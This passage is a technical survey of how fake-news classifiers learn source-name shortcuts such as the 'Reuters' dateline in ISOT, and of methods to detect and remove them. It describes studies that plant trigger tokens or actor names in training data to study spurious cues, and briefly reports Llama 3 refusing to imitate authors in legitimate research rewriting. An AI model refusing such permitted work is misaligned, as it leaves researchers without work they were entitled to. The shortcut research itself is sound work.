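4. Compare the best rules with always guessing the more common label.

On ISOT, the rule based on "(Reuters)" beats guessing by 47 points.

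Accuracy is a poor guide to words that occur in few articles, so researchers also use scores for the association between a word and a label. The odds ratio compares the odds of "real" with and without the word. For "(Reuters)" it is

(21,248 × 23,472) / (9 × 169) ≈ 328,000

By comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava give an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" and contradiction in MNLI. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common the label is among articles with the word and among all articles:

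PMI = log₂ [p(label | word) / p(label)]

For "(Reuters)" and "real" this is log₂(0.9996/0.477), or 1.067 bits. A word that occurs in only five articles, all of them real, scores 1.068 bits and would rank above the agency's name. The odds ratio has a similar weakness, because it is infinite for any word that occurs in only one class. A minimum count or a significance test, such as the z-test of Gardner and colleagues, helps. Testing tens of thousands of words at once also requires a correction for the many that will pass by chance.

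A word can also score high because it is legitimate evidence for the label. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked words by PMI in CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, the top ten were all insults. None named the groups whose mention is the known problem in that dataset.

Thibault and colleagues ran a keyword check on 26 datasets of short claims and eight of longer texts. For each dataset, they trained a random forest on the 40 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the", and compared its macro-F1 with that of random guesses made in proportion to the labels, which score about 0.5. They flagged six datasets of each kind. The random forest scored 0.918 on ISOT, tied for the highest, and 0.395 on LIAR, which they did not flag.

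The ISOT score shows that common words separate the classes, but not which words do it. House style may contribute a good deal through words such as "said". For the claim datasets with the highest scores, Thibault and colleagues also counted individual words by label:

| Dataset | Word | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | fact | 17 | 9,367 |
| IFND | court | 937 | 82 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Biden | 44 | 10,620 |
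| TruthSeeker2023 | Trump | 6,229 | 3,651 |
| MM-COVID | clinic | 134 | 0 |
| Twitter16 | Steve | 0 | 15 |

"Fact" in IFND may come from the headlines of fact-checking articles ("Fact check: ..."), which would make it a trace of the source, much like a dateline. The 15 claims about Steve are too few to affect a classifier much.

A check limited to frequent words misses cues that are spread over many rare ones. For example, a corpus might have equal numbers of articles from each of 50 reliable and 50 unreliable outlets, with every article containing its own outlet's name and no other. Each name would occur in 1% of the articles. No name would be among the 40 most frequent words, and a rule based on one name would be right 51% of the time, but a classifier that had learned all 100 names would always be right. Large collections such as NELA-GT are closer to this case than to ISOT. If the outlets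 are known, a researcher can combine the names into one feature, such as "contains the name of a reliable outlet", and test it.

House style is even harder to detect from individual words, as Verma showed by deleting words from the ISOT vocabulary. Shuffling the reliability labels among outlets, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a better check, as is a source-disjoint split, in which no outlet appears in both the training and test data.

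A corpus that passes one check may still fail another. *When Benchmarks Mislead* compares the average length of real and fake articles. In Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu corpus, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A model trained on it labelled 99.7% of articles as fake when tested on a second, balanced Urdu corpus. (The paper gives the macro-F1 as 0.005, but that must be the F1 for real articles alone, since the macro-F1 of such a model would be about 0.34.) ISOT passes the length check because its real and fake articles are similar in length, but it still has a source-name shortcut.

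### Changing the name in an article

To test whether a trained model uses the source name, a researcher can change only the name and run the model again. In the ISOT story that begins "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - U.S. President Donald Trump", for example, the researcher can delete "(Reuters)", replace it with "(AP)", or delete the whole dateline. The researcher can also insert a Reuters dateline at the start of a fake article.

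The table shows what might happen with the invented model from the discussion of necessity. The model starts from log-odds of +2 for "fake", and the name adds −5. The other words add −1 in the real story and, say, +1 in the fake one. "AP" has no weight, and "Washington" has a weight of −0.2, which is included in the real story's −1.

| Article | Log-odds of "fake" | Probability of "fake" | Prediction |
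|---|---|---|---|
| Real story, unchanged | −4 | 0.02 | Real |
| Without "Washington" | −3.8 | 0.02 | Real |
| Without "(Reuters)" | 1 | 0.73 | Fake |
| With "(AP)" instead | 1 | 0.73 | Fake |
| Fake article, unchanged | 3 | 0.95 | Fake |
| With "(Reuters)" added | −2 | 0.12 | Real |

The edit to "Washington" is a control that shows whether the model reacts to any change in the opening. Swapping names is usually a fairer test than deleting them, because the text still looks like a news story. If the label stands for truth and a swap changes the prediction, one of the two predictions must be wrong.

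The last step is to repeat the edit on many articles and count the changed predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define such a count for images, and it carries over to text:

spurious score = P(f(x with the cue) = c | f(x) ≠ c)

Here c is the class that goes with the cue, and x is an input without the cue. For ISOT, one would add a Reuters dateline to each fake article that lacks the name and that the model labels fake, then calculate the share that switch to "real". Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as free of it if the score was below 0.1. Recording the change in probability is also useful, since a confident model's probability can shift a long way without changing its answer.

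Published tests of this kind seem to be rare for outlet names in trained news classifiers, although researchers have swapped the names shown to language models. The closest tests change something other than the outlet name. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) replaced names to reverse the political party in a text, and separately negated sentences. Most predictions stayed the same, but changing names had more effect than negation, which normally reverses a sentence's meaning. The model trained on a Kaggle corpus of fake news reacted more than the one trained on LIAR. The Princeton test in *SoK* kept the outlet and altered the facts, so it could show that a classifier ignores facts but not that it responds to the name.

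*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) changed the style instead, by rewriting 50 real entertainment articles as harder news. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed six of its answers, three in each direction, so it labelled five articles fake both before and after the rewriting. GPT-5.2 changed nine answers, and its total rose from 11 to 16. A researcher should therefore compare predictions article by article rather than comparing totals. The rewriting also shortened the articles from 231 words to 139 on average and removed nearly half of the names in them, so style may not be what changed the answers. Swapping a single name avoids this problem because the rest of the article stays the same.

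### Do attribution methods find a planted word?

A swap test only works if the researcher already has a name to swap. Attribution methods such as LIME could supply candidates, provided they rank a shortcut word near the top. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this by planting words so that they knew the right answer:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, for instance one token that always goes with one label.
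2. Copy some training examples, insert the token at random positions, and set the label to match. The new examples enlarged each dataset by 20%.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new examples that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Rank the words of each test example with every attribution method and see where the planted tokens come.

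They used three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences have about 20 tokens; IMDB, with whole film reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Besides the single token, they planted two kinds of two-token shortcut. In one, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In the other, the order of the two tokens determined the label. The models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the planted examples correctly, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data, so the first group was using the planted tokens.

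If there are k planted tokens, precision is the share of them that a method ranks in its top k. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find them all. If a method ranks two planted tokens first and thirteenth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 13.

The methods had many settings. For example, a gradient contains one number for each dimension of a token's vector, and researchers can combine these numbers into one score by taking the gradient's length (the L2 norm) or the mean. Integrated gradients requires choosing a baseline text, and LIME requires choosing how many altered copies of the text to use. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM.

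| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, masked baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
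| LIME, 100 copies | 0.67–0.91 | 0.44–0.80 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.50–0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

(The integrated gradients rows use the model's raw outputs, not its probabilities. For the LSTM, the masked baseline consists of the token for unknown words, which LIME also used to hide words in both models.)

The simple gradient with the L2 norm worked best for BERT, though some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign and so can't show which label a word supports. The same gradients were nearly useless when averaged instead. On the toxic comments, a reader would have had to check 48 words on average to find one planted token, compared with one word for the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group using gradient methods had found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time.

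For the LSTM, the L2 norm did badly on two-token shortcuts, but gradient times input found every single-token shortcut. Of the methods in the table, only LIME with at least 1,000 copies reliably found single-token shortcuts in both models. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 copies made little difference.

"Reuters" resembles the single-token case, while names such as "Natural News" are closer to the two-token cases. But the test was easier than real news in one respect, because only the planted tokens predicted the label. In ISOT, "said" and dozens of other words also predict the label and can rank above the name. Every test example also contained the shortcut, so the results don't cover articles where the absence of the name makes the model predict "fake".

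### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, who knew which word to look for, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then tested attribution methods; TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user chooses; and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

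The attribution methods could highlight the tag if the image contained it and the user knew to check for it. They mostly failed to reveal the blur. They also highlighted the tag to some extent in models that didn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

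| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only with a warning. Attribution and TCAV still helped without one, lowering the median from 4 to 3.

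One advantage of text over images is that most people recognise an outlet's name when it tops a ranking. Loyd found "Reuters" this way without looking for it. The name is like the hospital tag in this respect, but house style is more like the blur, because it affects the whole article and no single highlighted word reveals it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) qualifies the earlier pessimistic result, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It bases this on how much their explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut. The earlier results from Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this claim. They compared explanations from faulty and sound models on images without the tag, and three of the four attribution methods had similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. But a user normally has no sound model for comparison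 and may not notice the difference.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) examines errors caused by a cue that is missing from the input. The researchers planted a patch in the training images of a classifier for sheep and another class. When the model misclassified a test image of a sheep, a standard attribution method highlighted the sheep, because the patch that caused the error wasn't in the image. To find the patch, the researchers had to trace the prediction back to the training images and the regions within them that mattered. Similarly, when an ISOT model labels an accurate local news story fake, nothing in the story explains the error, but the Reuters datelines in the training articles might.

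### Attention heads that decide early

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for the parts of a model that process a shortcut. They used actors' names in IMDB film reviews, which closely resemble outlet names in news articles. In 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with that of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews and tested it on about 10,000 others, each in three versions, with the original name, the good actor's name and the bad actor's name.

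The wrong actor's name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained the planted names, the model misclassified every review with the wrong name. Even a name that occurred in 0.1% of the reviews, and appeared with the expected label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by 4 points. A check of the 40 most frequent words would miss names this rare.

To trace the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a positive review with the bad actor, then on the same review with a random name of the same length, and stored the output of every component in the second run. They then repeated the first run with one stored output at a time in place of the original one. If this changed the answer a lot, the component was part of the shortcut. They measured the change with the logit difference,

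LD(z) = z · (W_A − W_B)

where z is a component's output and W_A and W_B are the vectors the model uses to score its two possible answers, A for negative and B for positive.

The effect came mainly from a few attention heads in the last layers, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first layer attached information to the actor's name, and these heads used that information to shift the answer towards one label, regardless of the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. When they transferred only this path from a run with the bad actor to a run with a random name, the transfer reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

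Head-based token attribution is a method based on this finding. For each word, it multiplies an important head's attention to the word by the logit difference the head would produce from that word, then adds up the products over all important heads. It separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another, and it needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. Both methods did better than integrated gradients.

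Finally, they switched the important heads off without retraining the model.

| Review | Actor | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Bad | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Good | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss from the wrong actor fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. Nearly all the remaining loss is in negative reviews with the good actor.

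This would probably not work as well on ISOT. Over 99% of the film reviews had no planted name, so GPT-2 had to learn to classify them by their content. A model trained on ISOT would fall back on whatever else it had learned, mostly other signs of the publisher. The attribution method could also mislead in a news story. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so any word after the dateline can carry information about the agency. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that even a full stop may get a high score for this reason.

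### An automated search

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK combines a check of the data with an edit test and doesn't need a person to suggest the cue. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For ISOT, one such pattern might be whether the text contains "(Reuters)". The program then works through the following steps:

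1. It repairs faulty code, merges near-duplicates and runs each pattern on the training examples.
2. It tests the association between each pattern and each label on one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the other part.
3. It checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model (GPT-4o) edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model (Qwen3-32B) confirms that the label still fits.
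5. It calculates the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counts as a shortcut the model uses if Δp is negative, statistically significant, and above a minimum size in magnitude. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the accepted edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

In MNLI, the program found ten patterns, including the known ones for shared words and negation. The edit test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three of the patterns that BERT used to predict contradiction had no measurable effect on RoBERTa. Checking the data alone could not have shown this difference between the models.

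On film reviews, the edit test confirmed none of the five patterns in SST-2 and none of the eight in IMDB, although their average odds ratios were about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because the patterns were ordinary sentiment words. An edit that removes such a word has to keep the sentiment, so the text still contains good evidence for the label. But a news classifier that relied on an agency's name would change its prediction when the name was removed.

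In CivilComments, the program found ten patterns without using the dataset's annotations of which groups each comment mentions. Six contained group names, together covering six of the eight annotated groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to retrain the last layer of BERT on balanced data. This raised accuracy on the worst combination of group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. A different retraining method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut, by 12.6 points to 65.0%. No single method worked best on both tasks.

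UNMASK has not been tested on news, and two of its steps could fail on ISOT. The third step needs examples that contradict the pattern, and only about nine fake articles contain "(Reuters)". An optional filter discards patterns that cover too much of a class, on the assumption that they are part of the label's definition. The agency's name appears in 99% of the real articles, so a researcher would have to turn the filter off to keep that pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that the program can't find shortcuts based on style or topic, because such shortcuts can't be written as simple true-or-false rules. It could therefore find the agency's name in ISOT but not the house style that replaces it.

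## How to remove a source-name shortcut

To remove a source-name shortcut, researchers can edit the articles, change how the model learns from them, or collect different articles. A random split is a poor test of these remedies because the outlet still predicts the labels there, so a classifier that stopped relying on the outlet would probably score lower. Higher accuracy on outlets the classifier has never seen is a better sign of success.

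### Deleting the name

The usual first step is to delete the dateline and the outlet's name from both real and fake articles, as Verma did. Cleaning only the real articles would leave "Reuters" in fake articles that cite an agency report, making the word a sign of fake news.

A simple program might look for "(Reuters) -" in the first 80 characters and delete everything up to the dash. That works for "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -", but it fails on the story about the package of manure, because a correction note of more than 100 characters comes before the byline. Deleting only "(Reuters)" is worse, because the remaining "WASHINGTON -" identifies an agency story just as well to a model that uses punctuation as a feature.

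Other traces of the agency lie elsewhere in the articles:

- The note "Reuters has not edited the statements" becomes "has not edited the statements", which is still unique to the agency's roundups of Donald Trump's tweets.
- "A document seen by Reuters on Friday" becomes "a document seen by on Friday", a gap that few writers would leave.
- Some headlines begin with "Factbox:" or "Exclusive:". In Verma's cleaned corpus, "factbox" was among the strongest signs of a real article.
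- Stock codes follow some company names, as in "Amazon (AMZN.O)".

Each trace of a source needs its own removal rule, and someone has to notice the trace before writing the rule. On ISOT, deleting the source name lowers a linear classifier's F1 by only half a point, and Verma considers it infeasible to clean the corpus by filtering words.

The same problem occurs with many outlets. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets to predict whether each article leaned left, centre or right. They removed the names of authors and outlets from the text, then trained BERT to identify which outlet had published each article. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common outlet.

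*FakeSwarm* is an example of partial cleaning. Wu and Ye removed the source information but wrongly judged the subject labels uninformative. Their classifiers received only the body text, so the mistake didn't affect their scores, but it could mislead anyone who used the subject as an input. Their best model was 97.84% accurate on a random split, but they give no score for the uncleaned text, so the effect of their cleaning is unknown.

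### Masking all names

A more thorough method replaces every person, place and organisation with a placeholder. "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - U.S. President Donald Trump signed" becomes "PLACE (ORGANISATION) - PLACE President PERSON signed". This removes the agency's name, but the pattern at the start still identifies nearly every real article in ISOT, so the dateline has to be removed before masking.

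Masking also hides place names such as "Washington", which Verma found among the strongest cues after cleaning. But it removes much of what an article claims, so nobody can check a statement such as "PERSON signed a bill in PLACE".

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, used a milder version in training. For each training article, their program randomly chose to hide or delete either some of the words or some of the names, to keep the model from depending on any one of them.

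Random masking would do little against a cue as strong as "(Reuters)". If a program hid the tag in half of the ISOT articles that contain it, the tag would still be visible in 49.6% of the real articles and 0.02% of the fake ones. Naive Bayes would still give the tag's presence a log-ratio of 7.82, because both percentages would have halved. The log-ratio for its absence would shrink from −4.84 to −0.69. A missing tag would therefore count less against an article, but a forged dateline would count as much in its favor as before.

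### Training against an outlet classifier

Instead of editing the text, researchers can discourage the model from encoding the outlet. Baly and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first is adversarial training, which uses three components. An encoder turns each article into a vector, one classifier predicts the article's label from that vector, and another predicts its outlet. The encoder learns to minimise

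Σᵢ L_label(i) − λ Σᵢ L_outlet(i)

where each L is a classifier's loss on article i. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the outlet classifier does badly, while the outlet classifier itself keeps trying to do well. The number λ sets how much this contest matters, and 0.7 worked best.

The second method trains the encoder on triplets before it learns the main task. Each triplet has an anchor article a, an article p with the same political leaning from another outlet, and an article n with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet. All three are about the same topic. The loss is

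max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles' vectors and ε is a margin. If p is 3 units from the anchor, n is 2 units away and ε is 1, the loss is 2. Training reduces it by moving p closer and n further away, so articles group by leaning instead of by outlet. *FakeSwarm* used a similar loss without the condition about outlets. In ISOT that pulls all the Reuters stories together, which strengthens the shortcut.

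The table gives the accuracy on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. Only the first row's training data included other articles from the same outlets.

| Training | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets seen in training | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| New outlets, no remedy | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| New outlets, adversarial training | 40.6% | 46.2% |
| New outlets, triplets | 46.4% | 51.4% |

Always guessing the most common leaning would score 41.7%. The triplets raised BERT from below that level to about 10 points above it, but recovered only a third of the accuracy it had lost on new outlets. Baly and colleagues trained each model once and the test covers only 12 outlets, so the exact gains are uncertain.

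Neither method would work on ISOT. The triplets need articles from the same outlet with different labels. Baly and colleagues had such articles because 1,080 of theirs, about 3%, have a different leaning from their outlet's. ISOT has no Reuters articles labeled fake.

Adversarial training has a related problem. The common version of ISOT doesn't name the fake articles' publishers, so an outlet classifier could only separate Reuters from everything else. That is the same task as separating real from fake. If both classifiers do it equally well, their losses are equal and the encoder's objective becomes

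(1 − λ) Σᵢ L_label(i)

No value of λ removes information about the outlet while keeping information about the label. When λ is 0.7, the encoder still learns to recognise Reuters, but with a weaker signal, and when λ is above 1, it learns to remove information about the label.

### Recovering what the adversary removed

Adversarial training can also appear to have removed information when it hasn't. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict which of two American English dialects the author used. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since both dialects were equally common.

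They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the dialect from the encoder's vectors. It reached 56% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets from outside the adversarial training. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, the same kind of classifier had reached 64.5%. Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the dialect information, but a new classifier could still detect what remained.

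Adversarial training may fail to remove the information because the adversary and encoder change together. The encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, and it can do that by changing the vector while keeping the information. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets whose dialect the new classifiers consistently recognised contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates during training. New classifiers could recover the information from the training tweets too, so overfitting was not the explanation.

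Using five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but using more made training unstable. Accuracy was higher when dialect and sentiment were correlated. With an 80/20 imbalance, a new classifier reached 60.6% after training with one adversary and 58.6% with five. In ISOT, the imbalance between outlet and label is complete.

A news researcher should therefore repeat this check with outlets by freezing the trained encoder and training a new classifier to predict the outlet from its output. Baly and colleagues measured accuracy on new outlets but didn't report how well such a classifier could identify the outlet after adversarial training. The same check would be useful after switching off the attention heads that process a shortcut.

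### Discounting a biased model

Another approach is to build a model that uses only the shortcut, then train a second model to supply what the first one lacks. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combined the two in a product of experts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here b is the biased model's probability for each label, p is the second model's, and softmax rescales the products to sum to 1. Researchers keep the biased model fixed while training the second one, and afterwards use only the second.

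In ISOT, the biased model could be a classifier whose only input is whether the tag is present. It gives a Reuters story a 0.9996 probability of being real. If the second model gives a probability of 0.5, the combined probability is also 0.9996, so the loss is almost zero and the second model learns almost nothing from the story. Even if the second model gave 0.1, the combined probability would be 0.996.

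Clark and colleagues tested the idea with a planted cue that resembles a dateline. They put "0", "1" or "2" in front of the second sentence of each pair in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In one version, the token matched the correct label 80% of the time. In another, it matched only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled one label out. In a third, a marker at the end of the sentence showed whether the first token was reliable. In the test set, the tokens were random.

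| Training | Usually right | Usually wrong | With marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Product with learned trust | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Random tokens in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The product of experts recovered most of the loss in the first two versions but overcorrected in the third. There, the second model had learned to cancel the biased model's mistakes in advance. When the marker showed that the token was unreliable, the second model gave the label indicated by the token an average probability of 22.5%, below the neutral value of one third.

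Learned trust fixes this by multiplying log b by a number g(x) that the model computes for each example. But the model can set g(x) near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. A penalty prevents that, although Clark and colleagues chose its strength using the test data.

The product of experts lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 81.3% on examples where the token still matched the label 80% of the time. A loss is expected there because the token helps predict the label.

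### Reweighting the articles

The reweighting in the table gives each training example a weight of 1 minus the biased model's probability for the correct label. The examples that the shortcut gets wrong then count most. With the tag as the shortcut, the ISOT articles would have these weights:

| Articles | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real with "(Reuters)" | 21,248 | 0.0004 | 9 |
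| Fake with "(Reuters)" | 9 | 0.9996 | 9 |
| Real without it | 169 | 0.993 | 168 |
| Fake without it | 23,472 | 0.007 | 168 |

Real and fake articles now have equal weight with and without the tag, so the tag no longer predicts the label. But half of the weight falls on 178 articles. Many of the 169 real ones are probably roundups of Trump's tweets, which have no dateline. A model trained this way might learn to recognise those roundups, and it could still use house style, because every real article comes from Reuters. The product of experts has the same problem, because if the second model starts out undecided, its initial errors are the same size as these weights.

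Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) doesn't need a biased model. The researcher divides the training data into groups, for instance by label and tag, and the algorithm minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. One of the four groups in the table has only nine articles, which a neural network could memorise. If the researcher grouped by outlet instead, the group of fake Reuters articles would be empty, and no weighting can make up for that. Clark and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of reweighting, because the method needs at least a few examples without the bias.

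Reweighting can work well if such examples exist. On HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for the product of experts.

These methods require the researcher to know the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-built biased model with a weak learner, trained in the ordinary way and assumed to find the shortcuts by itself. The main model then learns from the weak learner's errors through a product of experts. On ISOT, a weak learner could learn both the outlet's name and much of its house style. The main model would then learn from the articles whose outlet is hardest to recognise, but their labels would still come from their outlets.

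### Separating names from the rest of the text

Zhu and colleagues applied a similar idea to names in fake news. In their data from Weibo, a Chinese social network, 97% of the posts from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump were real, but only 33% of those from 2018 were. A classifier that had learned to label posts about Trump as real would mislabel many of the newer ones.

Their method trains two models together. One receives only the list of names in a post and outputs a score r_E, while the other receives the whole text and outputs r_P. The combined prediction is

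ŷ = σ(α r_P + (1 − α) r_E)

where α balances the two. An additional loss makes the first model predict the label from names alone. The researchers then discard it and use σ(r_P), in the hope that the second model has learned less about names.

They added the method to five detectors and tested them on later posts from Weibo and later articles from GossipCop, the celebrity news part of FakeNewsNet. Macro-F1 rose in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. BERT's score on Weibo, for example, rose from 0.760 to 0.771. None of these tests used a source-disjoint split, so they don't show whether the method helps with new outlets.

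For ISOT, the size of the gains is less of a concern than Zhu and colleagues' assumption that writing style generalises better than names. "Reuters" would count as a name, so the first model could learn it. But "said", the weekdays and the picture credits would mostly be left to the second model, which researchers keep.

### A recent test on new sources

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) combines an average of word vectors with 35 features that should depend less on the outlet. These features describe an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or repetition, and other programs extract them automatically. Faye, Icard and colleagues tested the combined model on English articles about the war in Ukraine from mainstream newspapers and propaganda sites.

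| Model | Random split: accuracy | Random split: F1 | New sources: accuracy | New sources: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.45% | 88.54 | 20.54% | 0.0 |
| Text and 35 features | 78.08% | 87.50 | 79.45% | 88.37 |

They conclude that the added features make the model more robust. But the scores look like those of models that give nearly every article the same label. With propaganda as the positive class, the text-only model's F1 of zero means it correctly identified no propaganda articles. If 20.54% of the articles were mainstream, it could have reached its accuracy of 20.54% by labeling everything mainstream. Labeling everything propaganda would then give an accuracy of 79.46% and an F1 of 88.55. The larger model did no better than that on new sources, and neither did the text-only model on the random split.

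The added features may have changed which label the model predicted more often, but the results don't show that it could distinguish the two classes. ROC-AUC, or accuracy for each class separately, would measure this better.

### Rewriting the articles

House style runs through the whole text, so a language model might remove it by rewriting every article. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on 16 misinformation datasets in *Truth over Tricks*, but they planted cues such as tone and sentiment and didn't study outlet names.

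Llama 3, a small language model, first added a cue to the texts. If the cue was tone, the model might make the false training texts formal and the true ones informal, then reverse the pairing in the test texts. A detector that relied entirely on tone would have a test accuracy close to 0%, and one that ignored both tone and truth would score about 50% if the labels were balanced.

Three of the seven detectors used methods designed to resist dataset biases. They scored 77% to 78% on the original data, but only 7% to 23% with cues for sentiment, tone or word choice, or after general rewriting. Their debiasing methods evidently didn't stop them from learning the new cues. Two language models were prompted without being trained on the data. Their scores hardly changed, but were only 54% and 59% on the original data.

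Wan and colleagues then rewrote the texts again, before both training and testing. In one version they paraphrased each text, in another they summarised it, and in a third they made the planted cue neutral, for instance by removing emotional language. The table gives BERT's average accuracy, which was 78.1% on the original data.

| Planted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
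|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

Rewriting removed much of the effect of tone and word choice. The effect of sentiment was harder to remove. Even summarising the texts left BERT's accuracy at 40%, so many of its predictions probably still followed the planted cue. The largest relative improvement the paper reports, 838%, is a rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. Rewriting the texts twice sometimes worked better. On AntiVax, a dataset of tweets about vaccines, neutralising sentiment raised another detector's accuracy to 44.8%, and then summarising the neutral texts raised it to 69.2%.

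The age and gender cues had little effect in the first place, because Llama 3 was bad at imitating writers of a particular age or gender. In those rows, rewriting lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, perhaps because it changed some of the facts. Changing facts is a serious risk when the label is supposed to mean "true", since one wrong number can make an accurate report false.

Llama 3 also often refused to imitate such authors when the text contained misinformation. If a researcher left these refusals in the data, a classifier would have a new shortcut for identifying false texts.

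Summarizing the ISOT articles could remove the dateline, the picture credits and most uses of "said". The summaries would keep the topic, which could still reveal the source because Reuters and the unreliable sites cover different topics. A researcher could measure how much information about the source remains by training a classifier to predict the outlet from the summaries.

### True and false articles from the same outlet

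All the remedies so far leave the labels unchanged. In ISOT, a rule about outlets fits the labels at least as well as a rule about truth, so a model can't learn from its loss which rule the researcher wants. For that, the corpus has to contain articles that the two rules would label differently.

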